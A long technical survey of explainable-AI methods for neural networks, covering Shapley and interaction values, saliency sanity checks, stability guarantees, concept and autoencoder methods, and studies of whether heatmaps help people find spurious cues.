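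Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem of suppressors. Suppose s and d are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. If only x1 = 4 is known, the expected output is 2, because on average half of x1 is disturbance. If only x2 = 3 is known, the expected output is 0, and if both are known it is 1. Adding x2 first therefore changes nothing, while adding it after x1 lowers the expected output from 2 to 1. The conditional Shapley values are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, so the suppressor x2 still gets a score.

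The defence also makes "the model uses x2" sound more informative than it is. This model outputs s, which is independent of x2. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove the effect of sex from another feature, such as a biased test score. An auditor can't tell from a large score for sex whether the model discriminates or corrects for discrimination. The score describes the formula accurately, but the auditor also needs to know how the features are related.

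For linear models, there is a remedy that looks at one feature at a time. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) state it as

a_i = Cov(x_i, f) / Var(f)

This measures how feature i varies with the output and assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models by starting from a linear approximation near the input, such as LIME's.

But the association property is too strict as a general requirement. Suppose two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Together the inputs determine the target, but neither is associated with it on its own, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. *cc-Shapley*, which Haufe co-wrote, accepts that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

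Its own solution is to change how the other features enter the calculation. Its main example is a glucose test on a patient who has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. Conditional Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes, through the same collider bias as in the flooded cellar. *cc-Shapley* instead measures what we learn from a feature when we set the other features by intervention. Setting the glucose level by hand would break its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. For the signal and disturbance above, the same formula gives 1.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. These scores no longer add up to the output of 1, so the method loses completeness. It also requires a causal graph.

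From these cases, Haufe and colleagues draw the wider conclusion that researchers should find out what users need to know and define it formally before designing a method and testing it on data with known answers. They object that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then treat its output as the definition of importance. In their view, no existing method can serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a physician looking for spurious features and a developer who wants to drop unused inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the task first, and the advice is sound whether or not one accepts the association property. A formal definition can still miss what users want, as the product of two inputs shows, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this by formal means alone.

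### Watermarks on cats and dogs

LRP is known for exposing an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heatmap like LRP's shows that a network has learned to rely on a watermark. They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had one, and in a third, none did.

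The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. A measure of how well they separated cats from dogs (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Five attribution methods, including IG and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in these networks, but they also highlighted it in the other networks, even those trained on images without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's share of the score, while the training data explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector that did not use the network produced similar pictures.

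A bright watermark in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network learned to use it as a shortcut, though the heatmap may still fairly describe how the network reacts to the image. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse when half of the images in each class had one, falling from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the scores, which made evidence for a dog indistinguishable from evidence for a cat. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the watermark would be a more direct check.

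### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If an edge detector can produce a convincing heatmap, such a heatmap may have little to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights store what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. The test randomizes the weights one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A related test trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn the real connection between images and classes.

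According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's, failed these tests. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

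The example network shows how a backward rule can fail. Under the z⁺ rule, both hidden units pass their whole score to x1, the only input with a positive weight. x1 therefore gets the whole output whatever the output unit's weights are, as long as the output is positive. The gradient times input scores do depend on these weights, and change from (0, 2) to (1.5, 1) when the output changes from h1 − h2 to h1 − 0.5 × h2.

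A heatmap that stays the same whatever the weights are can't show what the network learned, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that a heatmap does show it. A method that turned the weights into arbitrary colours would pass, because new weights would give new colours. Noise also makes the test easier to pass. For IG on one image network, the correlation between pixel rankings before and after randomisation fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was random. But two heatmaps of unrelated noise also have a correlation near zero, and the 2021 study suggests that random weights make gradients noisier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still treats low similarity in this test as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model uses.

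Even a faithful method can be expected to produce some similarity between heatmaps when only the output layer is randomized, because the layers below it still respond to the image as before. In the example network, h1 stays at 3 and h2 at 1. If the two new output weights are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, h1 still has the larger effect on the output with probability 5/6. An accurate explanation would then still focus on h1, so a partial resemblance between heatmaps is weak evidence against a method.

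The test's result also depends on the images. If every photograph shows one object on a plain background, a heatmap of any network will probably outline the object, because there is nothing else to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld instead created images with two objects. They trained one network to recognize the first object and another to recognize the second, and compared both with a random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, and so did the plain gradient, since both highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the other.

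CLEVR-XAI reverses the original result, with guided backpropagation scoring 0.58 and Grad-CAM 0.09. Arras and colleagues argue that the weight test is at fault because it uses an altered network instead of the one that needs explaining. A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different things. Guided backpropagation can find the object a question is about while depending only weakly on how the upper layers use it. The weight test is useful for rejecting methods that fail completely, but not for ranking the others.

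### The same prediction with a different explanation

Two images that look alike and get the same prediction can have very different heatmaps. Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric reason in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). All the inputs with a given output form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction.

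They prove that the greatest curvature of the surface, multiplied by the distance travelled along it, limits how far the gradient's direction can turn. On a circle, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a step of 0.05 along the circle turns the perpendicular by 0.3 degrees if the radius is 10 and by 29 degrees if it is 0.1. The path along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between its ends, so two inputs that are very close together may still have very different gradients. Because the bound is an upper limit, high curvature allows large changes in the explanation but doesn't guarantee them.

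This problem is extreme in rectifier networks, because their surfaces are flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. In the example network, the inputs with an output of 2 form an L with its corner at (2, 2). Because of this corner, the scores from IG and gradient times input jump from (0, 2) at the input (2.01, 2) to (2, 0) at the input (2, 2.01), although the output is 2 at both points.

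Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature by replacing each rectifier max(0, z) with a smooth curve called softplus:

(1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β makes the bend gentler. With β = 10, the scores in the example network are about (0.95, 1.05) at (2.01, 2) and (1.05, 0.95) at (2, 2.01). But the smoothed network outputs 1.94 at these points instead of 2, so the scores explain a slightly different function.

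An explanation of how small changes affect the output should sometimes differ between nearby points. At (2.01, 2), a small increase in x2 raises the output but a small increase in x1 doesn't, and at (2, 2.01) the reverse is true. The smoothed scores are better for showing which inputs the output depends on overall. For either purpose, an explanation that a tiny disturbance can reverse is a poor basis for a decision about a patient or a loan. People can also alter a model so that its explanations mislead while its predictions stay nearly the same.

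### What stability guarantees cover

Earlier guarantees limited how much a whole heatmap could change, usually by a single number per image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for each pixel. They add random noise to the image many times, compute a heatmap each time, and mark a chosen percentage of the pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel gets the same mark in a large enough share of the heatmaps, they certify it, and otherwise they give no verdict. The guarantee holds for every change to the image whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, is less than

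R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required share of heatmaps, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. Because the method estimates the shares from 100 noisy copies, the guarantee comes with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

This radius is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value can move by only 0.00026, far less than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file. The radius also allows a single value to change by 0.10 if the others stay fixed. The guarantee covers only the smoothed marks that label each value important or unimportant, not the original scores.

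Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five image networks. In pixel-level heatmaps, they could certify the most pixels for RISE, which averages the network's outputs over many random masks, followed by LRP. They could certify almost none for IG and gradient times input. They also arranged four images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels lay in the right image. RISE, LRP and occlusion located the right image almost perfectly when they marked only the top 10% of pixels. In a deletion test on one network, the network's confidence fell fastest with RISE and LRP. The researchers have no stake in LRP, so their results are useful independent support for it.

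The grid test also shows that a stable heatmap can be useless. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had more certified pixels than most other methods, but they found the right image no better than chance. Their heatmaps were nearly constant grid patterns, which noise could hardly change.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) guarantee that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the explanation. They show a network only the features that an explanation selects and then add others. In one photograph, the network correctly classified a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts that LIME selected, but adding three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef". Someone who saw only LIME's selection would have trusted that explanation too much.

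An explanation has hard stability if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave it unchanged, which random sampling can estimate for any model. To get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, one needs

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the model, however many features there are. An earlier method needed a smoothed model that averages over inputs with randomly removed features. When each feature had a 25% chance of staying in, it could cover at most two added features, and the guarantee applied to the smoothed model instead of the original.

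Jin and colleagues also offer a statistical certificate for hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all possible additions would change it, but not that none would. On image networks, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods, while on a language model the methods differed less clearly. All these results come from inputs with most of their features missing, so they also depend on how the model handles incomplete images and sentences.

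## Explaining by combinations of features and by concepts

Even a stable attribution that passes every faithfulness test gives each feature only one score. These scores cannot show the main fact about the example network, that neither input has any effect without the other. At (3, 2), the network's Shapley values with zero replacement are (1, 1). The model x1/3 + x2/2 has the same output and Shapley values at this point, although its inputs act independently. To tell the two models apart, an explanation must also score pairs of features.

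### Shapley interaction values

The Shapley interaction value measures what two features do together beyond their separate effects:

Φ_ij = sum over all sets S without i and j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (2 (d − 1)!)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The last bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally between Φ_ij and Φ_ji. Subtracting all of a feature's interactions from its Shapley value leaves its main effect, so the main effects and interactions add up to the same total as the Shapley values.

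With two features, the only possible S is the empty set, and its weight is 1/2. For the example network, the bracket is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so Φ_12 and Φ_21 are both 1 and the main effects are 0. For x1/3 + x2/2, the bracket is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction and each input has a main effect of 1.

Interaction values depend on the value function, just as Shapley values do. If f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1, the conditional value function gives an interaction term of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2 at (1, 1), although f contains no interaction.

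### Age, sex and the risk of death

In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg and colleagues applied interaction values to a tree-based model they trained to predict mortality from 79 features of 14,407 people in a US health survey. The Shapley value of age rose with age, as expected, but it often differed between people of the same age. The interaction values showed that part of this spread came from sex, because the difference in risk between men and women changed with age.

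Samek and colleagues retell this example to show what single-feature scores can hide. In their account, young women have a slightly higher risk than young men, men have a much higher risk at 60, and the two are level in old age. But the original study found that being male always raised the predicted risk. Samek and colleagues probably read the interaction without the main effect. Suppose being male raises the risk score by 0.5 on average, and the interaction with age changes this by −0.2 at 30 and by +0.3 at 60. The interaction changes sign, but men have the higher risk at both ages, by 0.3 and 0.8.

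Samek and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from such values, because unobserved effects such as collider bias can distort them.

### Integrated Hessians

Gradient methods find interactions with second derivatives, which measure how the slope along one feature changes as another feature changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that an integrated gradients (IG) score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply IG to it again. The result shows how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, it is

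Γ_ij = (x_i − r_i)(x_j − r_j) × ∫∫ s t × [second derivative for i and j at r + s t (x − r)] ds dt

with s and t both running from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Hessians, takes its name from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(r), and each feature's main effect is again what remains of its IG score.

The main example for Integrated Hessians is a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output is the same with both inputs on as with both off, so IG with a zero baseline gives each input a score of zero in both cases. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on, which shows that two positive effects have cancelled.

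But its division into main effects and interactions is debatable. For x1 × x2 at (1, 1), with a reference point of zero, the second derivative is 1 and the integral is 1/4, so both interaction entries are 1/4. Both main effects are also 1/4, so half of the output counts as main effects even though neither input changes the output alone. Shapley interaction values assign the whole output to the interaction.

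Rectifier networks cause another problem. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each rectifier with the smooth softplus curve, which requires no retraining. They prove that, for a one-layer network, more smoothing also reduces the number of steps needed to approximate the integral.

Smoothing does not help with the example network at (3, 2). The line from the reference point (0, 0) to (3, 2) stays on one side of the bend at x1 = x2, so the interaction score approaches zero as the smoothed network approaches the original. The line from (0, 1) crosses the bend halfway, and each interaction entry approaches about 0.52. Integrated Hessians can thus miss an interaction when its path does not cross the bend.

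The method showed why two models disagreed about the sentiment of "this movie was not bad". A transformer classified it as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative, and its strongest interactions, such as "movie bad", were also negative.

Janizek and colleagues also ran a version of remove-and-retrain on simulated data with 20 known interactions among ten features. They write in the text that Integrated Hessians beat every other method, but in the graph's caption they make an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which took far more computation.

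### Why two images look similar to a network

When a model compares two inputs, it is natural to explain its output by pairs of features, one from each input. Many systems turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and measure similarity by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A heatmap over one image can't show which part of the other image each region matched.

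BiLRP, from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, runs LRP separately for each entry φ_m of the representation and multiplies the results:

R_ii′ = sum over m of [LRP score of feature i for φ_m(x)] × [LRP score of feature i′ for φ_m(x′)]

Suppose an entry is 4 for one photograph, with 3 from a bird's beak and 1 from the sky. For another photograph, the entry is 2, all from the beak. This entry adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the similarity, of which 3 × 2 = 6 goes to the pair of beaks and 1 × 2 = 2 to the pair of sky and beak. Eberle and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the similarity in rectifier networks without biases. Multiplying LRP results also avoids handling every pair of units in every layer.

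To test BiLRP, they trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP came closer to the true matches than three simple alternatives, including the special case of BiLRP with γ = 0, which introduced spurious negative scores. The best γ was small, and they set it to 0.09. But finding that value requires knowing the true matches, which aren't available for real images. The test also assumes implementation invariance, which LRP with a positive γ generally lacks.

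BiLRP exposed some unexpected matches when applied to VGG-16. The similarity of two photographs of large animals came mainly from a small white calf in one of them. In a golf video, the network's apparent ability to recognize a moving player depended partly on a small red object lying still in the grass.

The explanations also suggested that the network's last feature layer relied on too few details, such as eyes, to be useful for recognizing faces. A classifier built on that layer correctly identified 19% of the faces in one dataset, compared with 62% for one built on a middle layer. For historical astronomical illustrations, the explanations looked similarly narrow, but the last layer gave 96% accuracy and the middle layer 98%.

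*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later used BiLRP to study representations learned without labels. Researchers have also applied BiLRP to text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) compares it with integrated Jacobians, which multiply averaged gradients instead of LRP scores.

### The cost of scoring pairs

The mortality model's 79 features form 3,081 pairs, and the 50,176 pixels of a VGG-16 image form about 1.26 billion. Samek and colleagues note that interactions also need more data than single-feature effects to reach statistical significance, so when an input has many features, only the single-feature effects may be reliable.

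Computation time is another obstacle. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a five-layer network with 1,000 inputs. With 500 features, even a rough estimate of all the Shapley interactions would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods for a few features but faster for many, because graphics processors can compute second derivatives in parallel. BiLRP needs two LRP runs for every entry of the representation, so Eberle and colleagues compressed VGG-16's representation to 100 entries.

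Exact algorithms from 2025 have lowered the cost for some other models. They compute ordinary Shapley values, but the formula for Φ_ij can be rewritten as

Φ_ij = ½ [Shapley value of i when j is always known − Shapley value of i when j is never known]

Any fast method that can handle both cases, j always present and j always absent, therefore also gives the interactions. With a fixed reference point, setting j's reference value to x_j gives the first case, and changing x_j to its reference value gives the second. The polynomial-time results of Marzouk and colleagues for regression forests and weighted automata therefore extend to pairs. The product-kernel method of Mohammadi and colleagues also works because it can keep or drop j's factor. These shortcuts do not help with deep networks in general, for which even single-feature Shapley values are hard to compute.

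### Directions that stand for concepts

Another way to describe the joint effect of many features is to use quantities that the network computes from them. In the shoe shop, h1 is the number of left shoes and h2 is the number of spare left shoes. In these terms, the shop has two pairs because it has three left shoes and one of them is spare. LRP gives this explanation if it stops at the hidden layer, where LRP-0 assigns 3 to h1 and −1 to h2.

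In larger networks, a concept may correspond to a group of units or a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user chooses a concept, such as stripes, collects images with and without it, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents stripes, and the slope of the network's output in that direction shows whether more of the concept would raise the output.

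Samek and colleagues describe similar uses of occlusion and LRP. Occlusion alters the activations of the units that represent a concept, while LRP adds up those units' relevance scores. Continuing LRP's backward pass from only those units also shows which parts of the input contribute to the concept's score.

A network does not necessarily use a concept that can be read from one of its layers. In shops with at least as many left shoes as right ones, the total number of shoes is 2h1 − h2, so a linear classifier could learn the direction (2, −1) for "many shoes". Each step along this direction raises the output by 3, so TCAV would indicate that the concept raises the number of pairs. But the network never computes the total, and adding a left shoe would raise the total without adding a pair.

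### Finding concepts without choosing them

Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose concepts in advance. They learn a large set of directions and approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. A person or another model then names each direction from the inputs that activate it most.

This approximation need not be unique. The example network's hidden activations, (3, 1), can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), which describes three left shoes and one spare, or as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), which describes two pairs and one spare left shoe. Both sums are exact and use two directions. The choice of directions affects the explanation, because gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −1 in the first description and 2 and 0 in the second.

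Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, list further problems with sparse autoencoders: the learned directions can be difficult to name and can leave unpredictable gaps. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. It had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

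Some researchers now doubt that networks need untangling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that single units are already understandable. The best-known evidence against this was a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes its response to a V shape that both share. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted units in the network's last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

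Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. A follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found units in language models to be sparse, easy to describe and predictable. It is not independent support, because Cammarata co-wrote it and it comes from the same company, Goodfire. Knowing when a unit responds also doesn't show how much it contributed to a particular output.

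### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, replace the fixed list of directions with ordinary language. They train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. They measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

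A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the texts leave out some of the information. A text can also be false even if the reconstruction is good, because the measure doesn't require the words to mean what a reader would take them to mean. Some of the texts made false claims about the input, though usually on the right theme. For example, when the input was about a dynasty, the text might name one of its kings whom the input never mentioned.

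To test whether the texts describe something the model uses, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The text for the end of that line suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This is stronger evidence than a readable description alone, but it shows that the text captured the plan imperfectly.

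The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing its focus. The team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proven difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses translation tools for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The change also reflects an urgent need for safety work,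 so it is only limited evidence that a complete account is out of reach.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use LRP in the backward pass of a tool that reads concepts from a language model's intermediate layers. In their preliminary tests, the tool found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, one of which also used LRP.

### The hope for collective variables

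In their 2021 survey, Samek and colleagues hoped for explanations more compact than a list of concepts. Physicists often describe a system of many particles with a few collective variables. For example, they describe vibrations in a crystal as phonons, which are patterns of motion shared by many atoms, instead of following each atom. Samek and colleagues wanted methods that would automatically find such variables in a trained model and state its prediction as a short formula.

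In the shoe shop, the number of pairs is a collective variable. It combines both inputs and equals the output. Both descriptions of the hidden activations reconstruct them perfectly, but only the second contains this variable. Optimizing only for accurate reconstruction therefore does not favor the variable that makes the prediction simple.

People can build such variables into a model, as Eberle and colleagues did to compare astronomical tables in old textbooks. Their network detects digits and counts how often each two-digit combination from 00 to 99 appears, so 100 counts represent a whole page. The similarity of two pages is the dot product of their counts. For two tables with the same content, BiLRP showed that this network matched the right digits even when they were in different places, while VGG-16 relied partly on the tables' borders. However, the researchers chose what to count,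 and one pair of tables can't show how well the network works in general.

Later methods have only partly fulfilled the hope. Sparse autoencoders and text translations find quantities automatically, and the rabbit experiment shows that some of these quantities affect the output. But the methods don't supply the short formula. For example, the text for the couplet mentions a rabbit but doesn't state how the planned rhyme and the rest of the line combine to give the probability of the next word.

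## Readability, cost and use to people

A faithful attribution is of little use if people can't read it or if it takes too long to compute. In their 2021 survey, Samek and colleagues measured both properties for the three methods and two image networks of their pixel-flipping test. They saved the heatmaps as JPEG files and took a small file as a sign that a person can read the heatmap easily. They also counted how many explanations each method produced per second on a graphics processor:

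| Measure | Occlusion | Smoothed IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average file size on VGG-16, in bytes | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| Average file size on ResNet-50, in bytes | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second on VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204 |
| Explanations per second on ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 189 |

A method's speed depends mainly on how many times it runs the network. Occlusion with 32-pixel patches and 16-pixel steps takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs for a 224 by 224 image, and 8-pixel steps would take 625. IG needed 25 gradient computations, while LRP takes about three times as long as one ordinary run of the network.

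Even occlusion takes less than half a second to explain a single photograph, but explaining a million photographs on VGG-16 would take about 80 minutes with LRP, two days with IG and almost five days with occlusion. But occlusion works even on a model that the user can reach only through a website.

### Does a small file mean a readable heatmap?

File size measures how much detail a heatmap contains. JPEG compresses smooth areas well, so occlusion's coarse patches produce small files. A single-colour heatmap would produce the smallest file but be useless to the reader.

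Evidence is mixed on whether simpler heatmaps help people more. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared the JPEG size of heatmaps from six attribution methods with how much each method helped people predict a network's answers. In one task, the methods with the smallest files helped most, but in another there was no clear relationship. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews a study of bone fractures in which experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed heatmaps than from coarse ones.

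Readability also depends on the input features. Samek and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female speakers using the raw sound wave, a list of 8,000 numbers. LRP highlighted the outer edge of the wave, which meant little to a human reader. They trained another network on spectrograms, pictures that show which frequencies are present at each moment. Its heatmaps highlighted the lowest fundamental frequencies for men and the harmonics just above them for women. Accuracy also rose, from 91.7% to 95.9%.

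### Faults that heatmaps exposed

Samek and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as how much better people perform a task with it than without it. They consider such tests hard to set up, and their evidence that explanations are useful comes mainly from case studies.

The best-known example is the horse classifier that did very well in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition but relied partly on a watermark, a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of many horse pictures. Researchers had used these pictures for almost a decade without noticing the problem.

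That discovery was largely an accident, and nobody can inspect millions of heatmaps by hand. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automates part of the search. It computes a heatmap for every image in a dataset, blurs and rescales the heatmaps so that small differences don't matter, and clusters similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster. For the horse classifier, different clusters highlighted the horse, the poles at horse races and the copyright tag.

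SpRAy revealed that some of VGG-16's predictions of "garbage truck" relied on a watermark. The watermark occurred only in the training images, so relying on it made the network perform worse. The survey explains this in a footnote, which corrects the main text's suggestion that the watermark inflated the network's accuracy on the benchmark.

In the third case, Samek and colleagues trained VGG-16 to sort 26,580 photographs of faces into eight age groups. Their first LRP heatmaps, which used the epsilon rule in every layer, were too noisy to interpret. Heatmaps made with different rules at different depths showed that the network treated a broad smile as evidence against being over 60, probably because the training data contained few smiling old people. They then added a stage of training on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities before the final training on the original faces. Accuracy rose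 from 56.5% to 63.0%, and the smile no longer counted against old age. However, the network now appeared to use glasses as a cue for older men.

The heatmaps suggested what to fix, but they don't account for all of the gain in accuracy. A quarter of a million extra faces with known ages would probably have helped even if nobody had noticed the smiles. None of these cases compares people who had heatmaps with people who didn't. They show that experts can find faults this way, but not how many faults they miss.

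### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted faults in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on images in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background identified one of the classes. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

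On X-rays of hands, they compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the faulty network, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on a normal network given the same tagged images, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on images of cats and dogs. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

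Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
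|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude, by a demanding standard, that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. People with SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning, while people without explanations did not rate it lower. Müller counts this as a benefit. The heatmaps did raise doubts, but a median rating of 3 is too high to prevent a faulty model from being used in a hospital.

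*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of models that rely on a false cue with explanations of models that don't, but a user normally has only one model and doesn't know whether it relies on a false cue.

SpRAy may avoid part of the difficulty because it goes through the whole dataset. A heatmap can highlight a tag only in an image that contains one, and with SpRAy nobody has to guess which images to inspect. The method still works only if the cue shows up in the heatmaps and a person recognizes the resulting group as a fault.

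### Predicting a network's answers

Colin and colleagues tested a different skill. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images together with a network's answers. Some participants also saw heatmaps. After every five images, they had to predict the network's answers for seven new images, this time without heatmaps. There were three such rounds and three tasks:

- Husky or wolf: the network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow.
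- Two families of leaves: the outline of the leaf did not distinguish them, so participants had to find subtler features such as veins.
- Kit fox or red fox: the network got half of the images wrong, and participants had to work out when.

The score divides the participants' accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
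|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%. It had ranked last at locating objects in the CLEVR-XAI scenes, but a coarse heatmap is enough to show that a network is relying on the snow instead of the animal. No method helped in the fox task.

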